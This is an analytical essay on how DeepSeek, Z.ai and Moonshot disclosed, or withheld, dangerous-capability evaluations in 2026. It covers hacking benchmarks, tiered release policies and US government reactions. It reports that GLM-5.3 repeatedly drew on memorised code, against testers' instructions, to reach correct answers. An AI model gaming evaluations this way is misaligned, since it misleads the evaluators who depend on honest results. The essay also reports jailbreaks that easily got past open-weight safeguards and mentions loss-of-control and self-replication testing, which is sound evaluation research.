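DeepSeek's other public documents from this period were more general. On a page for users about its models' principles and training, DeepSeek presented openness as a way to protect users' right to know and reduce the risks of misuse. A paper attributed to DeepSeek and Alibaba went further, arguing that leading AI companies should adopt independent verification and be more transparent, according to a summary on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The summary is a weak source, and it doesn't make clear whether the companies or only some of their researchers endorsed the argument.

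The paper also criticizes China's registration system. By April 2025 companies had registered 3,739 AI tools, but a company whose application failed often got little explanation. A developer that can't tell why regulators reject applications has good reason not to volunteer anything alarming. This supports the view that Chinese developers kept quiet because of their own government, though it is at best indirect evidence of DeepSeek's motives.

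These general statements did not soon lead to detailed results, and DeepSeek's entries in the Future of Life Institute's table were still blank in mid-2026.

### The evaluation DeepSeek did not publish

The best evidence that a Chinese developer withheld dangerous-capability results is a September 2025 South China Morning Post story that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks. But the story relied on unnamed sources, DeepSeek didn't comment, and it didn't give the evaluation's scope or dates, as Chang and Hsiao noted in their report on the story for DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service.

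Chang and Hsiao also described the assessment as one of risks to "public safety and social stability". Chinese content regulation uses the term "social stability", so some of the tests may have concerned forbidden speech, although "frontier risk" usually refers to subjects such as weapons or hacking. Without the list of tests, nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much of the evaluation covered dangerous capabilities.

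By then, the Shanghai AI Lab had named DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in a study warning that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight, although no model it tested crossed the thresholds the lab considers intolerable. DeepSeek's silence kept its own view of the risk private, but could not stop Chinese regulators or American analysts from learning that the risk existed.

In Dye's theory, readers think worse of a silent developer once they suspect it has run tests, so the story should also have given DeepSeek more reason to publish. DeepSeek released nothing from the reported evaluation in the following months, which suggests that its results were worse than readers assumed, that publishing would have harmed it, or that it didn't much care what readers assumed.

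Chang and Hsiao cited experts who blamed the secrecy on Chinese regulators and investors. Those experts were explaining the habits of Chinese companies in general and did not claim to know why DeepSeek withheld this evaluation.

### DeepSeek in late 2026

Fourteen months after that story, DeepSeek let outsiders publish what it had not published itself. Concordia AI's assessment compared V4 Pro 0813 with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It covered harmful manipulation as well as hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. V4 Pro's attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics more often than its predecessor did, but less often than the other models.

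Concordia AI also tested the model with and without extra guardrails, which is the closest thing on record to an answer to CAISI. CAISI's 2025 jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's unfiltered weights almost every time. In the 2026 tests, the guardrails raised the model's resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, with the biggest gain in biology. If guardrails help the older models as much, customers of DeepSeek's hosted service are much better protected than CAISI's results suggested. Attackers who download the weights don't get these guardrails, so CAISI's criticism still holds for the people Washington worries about most.

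*DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. Like DeepSeek, Tencent had turned to outside testers, working with the safety companies Alice and Fangcun AI to test its Hy4 model before releasing it that month.

DeepSeek did not respond when the South China Morning Post asked about Concordia AI's assessment, even though DeepSeek had paid for the work and the main findings were fairly favorable. It also did not answer reporters' questions about the hostile House report or its own unpublished evaluation. Because DeepSeek doesn't comment on good news, bad news or leaks, it probably avoids the press in general, and its failure to answer any one accusation is little evidence that it fears the United States.

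#### The policy of 3 December

A week after the assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of an internal policy on systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from advanced models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's stated reason was that AI had improved rapidly and more and more research suggested that frontier models might be able to cause such harm, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. DeepSeek didn't mention the United States, export controls or CAISI in giving that reason.

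Under the policy, DeepSeek approves a model separately for its hosted service and for release as open weights. It compares each model, one risk at a time, with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and puts it in one of three tiers. The most detailed accounts are 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, in the business news outlet Yicai, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

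| Tier | The model's ability in one area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model comes to unacceptable risk, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee |
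| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and an unacceptable one |

Before DeepSeek releases a model openly, it must also test the model without the filters of its hosted service. This rule addresses the problem CAISI pointed out in 2025. It also commits the company to running dangerous-capability tests, so if DeepSeek follows its own rules, a blank entry for a new model will be hard to explain by a lack of testing.

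The tiers depend on what other companies have released. If the best open-weight model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the best closed model solves 70%, a DeepSeek model that solves 38% is in L1, one that solves 45% is in L2, and one that solves 72% is in L3. If a rival then releases an open model that solves 75%, the 72% model would drop to L1. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, so its decisions won't be this mechanical, but rivals' releases would still tend to lower its models' tiers.

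One reasonable argument for this approach is that an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one, so withholding the weaker model would protect hardly anyone. But each developer can point to the previous one's release, and the capability allowed in L1 then rises with every new model without anyone deciding that the new level is safe. CNAS also rejected this kind of comparison in *Red Lines*. Concordia AI's findings would put V4 Pro 0813 in L1 for every risk, but a CNAS analyst would still want to know how much the model could help an attacker.

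DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from departments such as management, safety, legal, product and operations, and it invites outside experts when needed. DeepSeek says the staff who evaluate models must be independent of those who release them. But every regular committee member comes from inside the company, and Liu cautioned that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

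The policy promises more openness about procedure than about results. The model card released with each model must list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and explain why it decided to publish. As ChinaTechNews pointed out, DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, and 刘 says the company records that analysis internally. This arrangement resembles the pass/fail certificates that DeMarzo and colleagues expected sellers to prefer.

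Disclosing even a tier without further detail could be awkward for a Chinese developer in Washington. If DeepSeek disclosed that a model was in L3 for cyberattacks, it would be giving American officials a quotable statement that the model matched the best closed models at hacking. The reported rules seem to allow it to avoid this by listing the risks without the tiers.

DeepSeek adopted the policy while its Entity List entry was still awaiting publication, and less than three months after American security agencies accused it of distillation. If scrutiny kept developers silent, DeepSeek should have been among the quietest then. 刘 instead grouped the policy with OpenAI's announcement on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet safety standards, and Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January. Chinese developers had also begun to publish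 by then, which fits the explanation based on custom.

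## Two disclosures made under scrutiny: GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before DeepSeek published its policy, two other Chinese developers had released hacking results. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and reported a high score for finding software flaws. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. Both companies were under US government scrutiny at the time. Z.ai had been on the Entity List for 19 months. Moonshot was not on the list, but the US Treasury Secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions in July, and US security agencies had accused the company of distillation in September.

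### What Z.ai reported about GLM-5.3

Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on 16 benchmarks, three of which measure hacking. CyberGym tests whether a model can find flaws, and ExploitBench tests whether it can exploit them. ExploitGym counts how many of 869 attacks a model can build within a time limit against ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

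| Z.ai's figures | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, attacks built in 2 hours | 105 | 29 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, attacks built in 6 hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labelled the Anthropic column Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen attributed the same scores to Mythos 5, the version of that model without cyber safeguards.

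GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's model on CyberGym by 0.7 points, or about ten of the 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran the test once, and a single score on that many tasks has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the lead means little. More importantly, KrASIA pointed out that Anthropic's model is still well ahead at exploiting flaws, as opposed to finding them.

Two choices of method slightly favor GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, Z.ai credited the model with every step it achieved in any of three attempts, which is more generous than averaging them. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 is identical to the one US and UK government testers published in July. If Z.ai took the figure from them and they had averaged their attempts, part of the doubling in score from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 comes from the difference in scoring.

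On ExploitGym, Z.ai adjusted the time allowed for each model's output speed, assuming 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In two hours, GLM-5.3 could produce about 828,000 tokens and K3 only 288,000. K3 would need six hours to produce a similar amount (864,000). GLM-5.3 built 105 attacks in two hours and K3 built 70 in six, so on this comparison GLM-5.3 built 50% more attacks, not nearly three times as many. Speed would still matter to an attacker with little time.

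The page also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 77.2% on CyberGym, within a point of the 78.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai had not published this score when it launched GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI had remarked that the developer reported no cyber results for the model. It is unclear from the page whether Z.ai had the score in June and withheld it, even though it would have impressed customers, or launched the strongest open-weight hacking model of the early summer without running the benchmark it had used for GLM-5.

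Z.ai also published hacking scores for its competitors' models. It ran ExploitGym itself on Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, and the CyberGym results on its launch page put DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 at 83.3%, about level with the best American models. That score would be public even if DeepSeek said nothing about its model's hacking ability.

Z.ai described the skill as "emergent" and wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected." GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer has an already trained model practise tasks. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts could be right if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and was then surprised at how well it learned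 to exploit them. "Emergent" is also a more comfortable word for a listed company to use in front of American officials, because it suggests the skill was an accident.

### The delay and the register of flaws

Z.ai said it would release the weights in about two weeks, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Until then, only selected partners could use the model. It planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. He compared the plan to Project Glasswing, the scheme through which Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos.

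As safeguards, Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening, monitoring and any identity checks work only while Z.ai runs the model on its own servers. People who download the weights get only the trained refusals. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people used or modified the model after the release.

Two weeks could still have helped defenders if they used the time to fix what the model had found. Z.ai opened a public register of vulnerabilities on the day of the announcement. On 18 August it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, noze reported, but Z.ai had disclosed the details of only 53. The other 2,383 were under embargo, as is usual while maintainers prepare fixes, so outsiders could not check most of the claimed findings. SC Media reported that some of the flaws were about 40 years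 old and described 1,097 as medium to high in severity, while Axios and noze described the roughly 1,100 most serious as critical or high.

The count is a poor measure of what GLM-5.3 can do alone. A security company, Clouditera, submitted 1,364 of the findings (56%), and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325. Specialists who know where to point a model and which of its reports to discard will find more flaws than the model would alone. Axios also credited the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so earlier versions may have found some of the flaws.

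The register was both a safety measure and part of a sales campaign, so Z.ai had a good commercial reason to publicize the model's cybersecurity skills. Besides OpenVuln, its code-scanning service, Z.ai promised an "Open Source Shield" initiative that would audit selected projects and add code auditing to ZCode, its programming product. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools, which a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. *The Batch*'s *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's price as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, with coding subscriptions from $18 a month.

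### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, 34 days after the announcement, compared with only a week for Kimi K3. Z.ai probably caused part of the delay, because CAISI could not download the weights before the end of August. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, quoted the assessment's main finding, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai's own public table already showed the same ranking.

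CAISI confirmed the developer's claim, but it would almost certainly have tested Z.ai's next model anyway. It had already tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 when their developers had published no hacking results for them. Washington gained about a month's notice from the disclosure.

Anthropic's analysis followed on 29 September. It agreed with Z.ai about GLM-5.3's ability but was much more alarming because the two companies chose different, though fair, comparisons. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's newest model by almost 24 points on ExploitBench. Fasano and colleagues compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but considered too dangerous to release, and found the two nearly equal at building complete attacks. CAISI's ExploitBench score for Mythos Preview, 57.2%, is also close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, although the set-ups differed.

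Fasano and colleagues objected mainly to GLM-5.3's safeguards. The simple techniques that got past them failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. They judged that Z.ai had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledged that defenders would benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its decision to restrict Mythos looks wiser if an open release looks reckless. But CAISI, which has no such interest, had reached the same view of GLM-5.3's ability.

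Irregular, the security firm, published the third test at the end of October. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the firm tested the released weights on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when an approach failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. In those three, it moved from its first foothold to other machines on the simulated network, and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract the target data. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. It had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and AsiaOne noted that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

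"At least once" is a lenient standard, and the model failed ten scenarios on every attempt. It is still the right standard for a defender, because an attacker can keep trying.

Irregular's other finding bears on Z.ai's headline score. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original can compare it with the altered version, which is easier than understanding why the code is unsafe. The researchers forbade the model to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way.

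CyberGym also uses real, mostly open-source software. To prevent cheating, Z.ai denied the model web tools, removed the code's version history and allowed connections to only a few essential sites. These steps do not erase what a model learned in training, as Irregular noted about internet restrictions in general, so some of the 84.5% may come from memory. Irregular saw closed models rely on memory too, so this probably inflates the American scores as well and is no reason to think Z.ai's figure is less honest than theirs.

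On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its own evaluation of how well GLM-5.3 develops attack code. It found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports Z.ai's claim of a doubling and makes it unlikely that the scoring rule on ExploitBench produced most of the gain.

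Five weeks after the weights were due, there was little sign of the harm Anthropic feared. According to Donweb's *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and he saw this as a weakness in the case for banning open models. But five weeks is a short time, and victims seldom learn which model an attacker used.

### The House report of November 2026

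On 20 November the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It is the best evidence so far of what American politicians do after a Chinese developer discloses a dangerous capability. The committees began their investigation in April, four months before GLM-5.3, so the disclosure did not cause it. They received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as well as classified briefings.

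The chairmen's foreword covers commerce first, then hacking. It cites two sources on GLM-5.3's hacking ability. One is "an American frontier AI developer", evidently Anthropic, which reported in September that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The other is NIST, CAISI's parent body, which identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. The passage omits Z.ai's own figures, the 84.5% and the 2,436 flaws, and its admission that it loses control of the weights.

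The omission is significant because politicians put their most striking evidence in a foreword. Z.ai's CyberGym score would have let the chairmen write that a company on the Entity List claimed to have beaten America's best model at finding flaws. They used the American tests instead. A government body's finding is harder to dismiss as marketing, and the comparison with Mythos Preview is more frightening than anything Z.ai published. But the report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't see all of the evidence.

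The foreword also mentions DeepSeek, which had published no hacking results of its own. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen, relying on public reports, wrote that the attacker had used a Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Within a few lines, the foreword cites both DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had disclosed such results, as examples of the danger.

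Some of the foreword's claims go further than the measurements. The chairmen wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's comparison implies a gap of four or five months. The chairmen may be right that no such gap is safe, but the gap had not closed on Epoch's index.

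The body of the report has five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. They choose these models for cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
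4. Releasing open weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

Only the fifth is about danger in the sense used here. The committees' press release (Select Committee on the CCP, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026) likewise says that the investigation focused on the models' origin, data and training, possible distillation, and how companies acquire the models. The foreword compares Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. This argument is about dependence, so it would apply even to a Chinese model that couldn't hack anything.

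The fifth finding makes it harder for a developer to reassure Congress with test results. If ordinary evaluations may miss what matters about Chinese models, a good result proves little, whoever ran the test.

The recommendations fall under five headings:

- Build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.
- Know which models American organisations are running.
- Share information about threats and strengthen defences.
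- Impose costs on illicit extraction, meaning distillation.
- Set durable rules and work with allies.

The longest part, about five pages, covers threats and defences, while the part on imposing costs takes up about one page. None of the headings mentions chips or the Entity List. The most punitive heading concerns how Chinese companies trained their models, which a hacking score neither proves nor disproves. The list therefore gives little support to a company's fear that a capability report would lead straight to new export controls.

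Z.ai still has reasons to worry. The report has a short annex on Zhipu, the company's older name, and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's cyber operations arm. Commerce put Z.ai on the Entity List for helping to modernise the military, and a hacking score looks worse to readers who already believe it did so. If Congress makes it harder for American companies to use Chinese models, Z.ai could also lose customers it can still serve despite the listing.

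None of this shows what American officials would have done if Z.ai had kept quiet. They would probably have done much the same, because CAISI and Anthropic would still have had the weights and the chairmen would still have had their two sources.

### What Moonshot reported about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on an in-house hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's predecessor had scored 33%.

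Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody outside the company knows what its tasks are, how hard they are, or how an American model would do on them. Moonshot promised to release the finished model's weights by 4 November. Outsiders could then run public benchmarks to learn whether K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench in the governments' joint test. They can't check the reduction without the version that scored 90.5%, which Moonshot did not release.

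Taken at face value, the figures show that removing the material doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but that the model kept most of the improvement over its predecessor. Its score rose by 48 points, which is 83% of the 57.5-point rise it would have had without the removal. An American reader who had seen CAISI report that K3 could sometimes complete an attack on a small company network would notice the remaining improvement first.

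Moonshot's launch post helps explain why so much of the hacking skill survived. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, for which the company used far more computing power on practice tasks across hundreds of fields, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about computer security. The post also reports big gains in ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. A model that reads code closely, works through long tasks and recovers from errors has most of what a hacker needs. Z.ai had similarly found that more post-training brought more hacking skill than it expected. Deleting the obviously offensive material can slow the growth of these skills, but a developer that wants a first-rate coding model probably can't avoid it.

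A real cut in ability, if large enough, protects an open-weight model better than a filter does, which gives this approach an advantage over Z.ai's. The House chairmen wrote that stripping the safeguards from an open model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. But that doesn't restore knowledge the developer never trained into the model. An attacker would have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more skill. The 81% result is on an unknown test, so it is hard to say whether this cut was large enough.

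### Biology and autonomy

Z.ai's page includes no test of whether GLM-5.3 could help with biological or chemical weapons. The closest result is 62.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests broad expert knowledge rather than dangerous knowledge. Moonshot's overview chart for K3.1 Pro covers 14 evaluations in coding, science and knowledge work, and the removal it announced concerned cyberattacks.

Both companies published evidence relevant to autonomy without labeling it as such. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 39.8% on PostTrainBench, up from 31.7% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark tests whether an agent can improve a language model by training it further, which is part of an AI researcher's job. The American developers report similar tests in their safety documents and compare the results with a threshold. Z.ai listed its score among the coding results, with no threshold and no comment on risk.

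Moonshot described an internal test in which K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking and then a controller for it, over 167 "missions" and 420 independent reviews. The model analysed its own experiments and changed its method when one approach failed, until the simulated person could walk for 11.2 seconds instead of falling over within moments. The company presented this as evidence that the model can sustain long coding tasks. A safety evaluator would read it as weak evidence about autonomous research, because Moonshot chose a single success and gave no count of failures and no human baseline.

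These two examples weaken the idea, which seemed plausible during the first half of 2026, that Chinese developers avoid the subject of autonomy altogether. The developers published what they had on autonomy when it made the product look good, but did not publicly ask whether the same ability might be dangerous.

### Less to lose or more to sell

Z.ai's disclosure partly fits the export-control hypothesis, which predicts that a developer already on the Entity List would speak first. But Z.ai's legal position was the same in June, when it launched GLM-5.2 without mentioning hacking, as in August, so it can't explain why the company changed its behaviour. The model had changed, with its ExploitBench score rising from 24.4% to 54.4%, which gave Z.ai a claim to rival Anthropic.

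Biology provides a better test of the two readings. If Z.ai's listing had freed it to talk about dangerous capabilities, it could have discussed pathogens as freely as software flaws. It published three hacking benchmarks, a register of vulnerabilities and a scanning service, but nothing on biology. A sales motive would produce this pattern, since only the hacking skill has paying customers. Z.ai may also have run no biology tests, which would fit the sales reading too, because a company that tests only what it sells has no reason to run them. The publicity doesn't seem to have driven users away, as Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a single month.

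The desire for sales doesn't explain Moonshot's disclosure well, because the company told customers that it had made its new model worse at something Z.ai was charging money for. At first sight, the hypothesis that scrutiny keeps developers silent explains it no better. Moonshot was the exposed company: it was not yet listed, was under threat of sanctions and relied on goodwill that it didn't have, so it should have been among the quietest.

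A wish to reassure Washington doesn't fully explain Moonshot's disclosure, so it doesn't rescue the hypothesis. A company that feared restrictions might announce a cut in hacking ability in the hope that good behaviour would prevent them, but if that were its only aim, it would have left out the numbers. By publishing the 33% and 81% figures, Moonshot showed American readers that the new model was far better at hacking than one that already worried them. By publishing the 90.5% figure, it also revealed that it knew how to build something stronger, which no American tester could have discovered because the stronger version never left the company. Disclosure had seemed to give little away because outsiders would find out anyway, but here Moonshot revealed a fact that silence would have protected.

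The same numbers can be read more cautiously. A score on an unpublished test can't be compared with an American model's, so nobody in Congress can use it to claim that Moonshot has matched Mythos. If the company wanted credit for restraint at the lowest political risk, a private scale was a sensible choice. This reading fits fear of Washington quite well, but it fits fear of Beijing about equally well. A week before the launch, the Chinese government published a draft that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code, and Moonshot was about to release such a model worldwide. The company probably couldn't have retrained the model in that week, but it could have decided what to say about it.

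Moonshot says it wanted to limit misuse. That explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets in arguments about motives, because the choice made the company's product weaker. Moonshot had also seen what happened to Z.ai in the ten weeks since August. Z.ai had attracted a CAISI assessment, which Moonshot had already been through with K3, and a harsh review from Anthropic that was mostly about safeguards. A developer drawing lessons from that would have concluded that Americans would measure the ability anyway, and that the criticism it could still address was about how easily other people could misuse the model.
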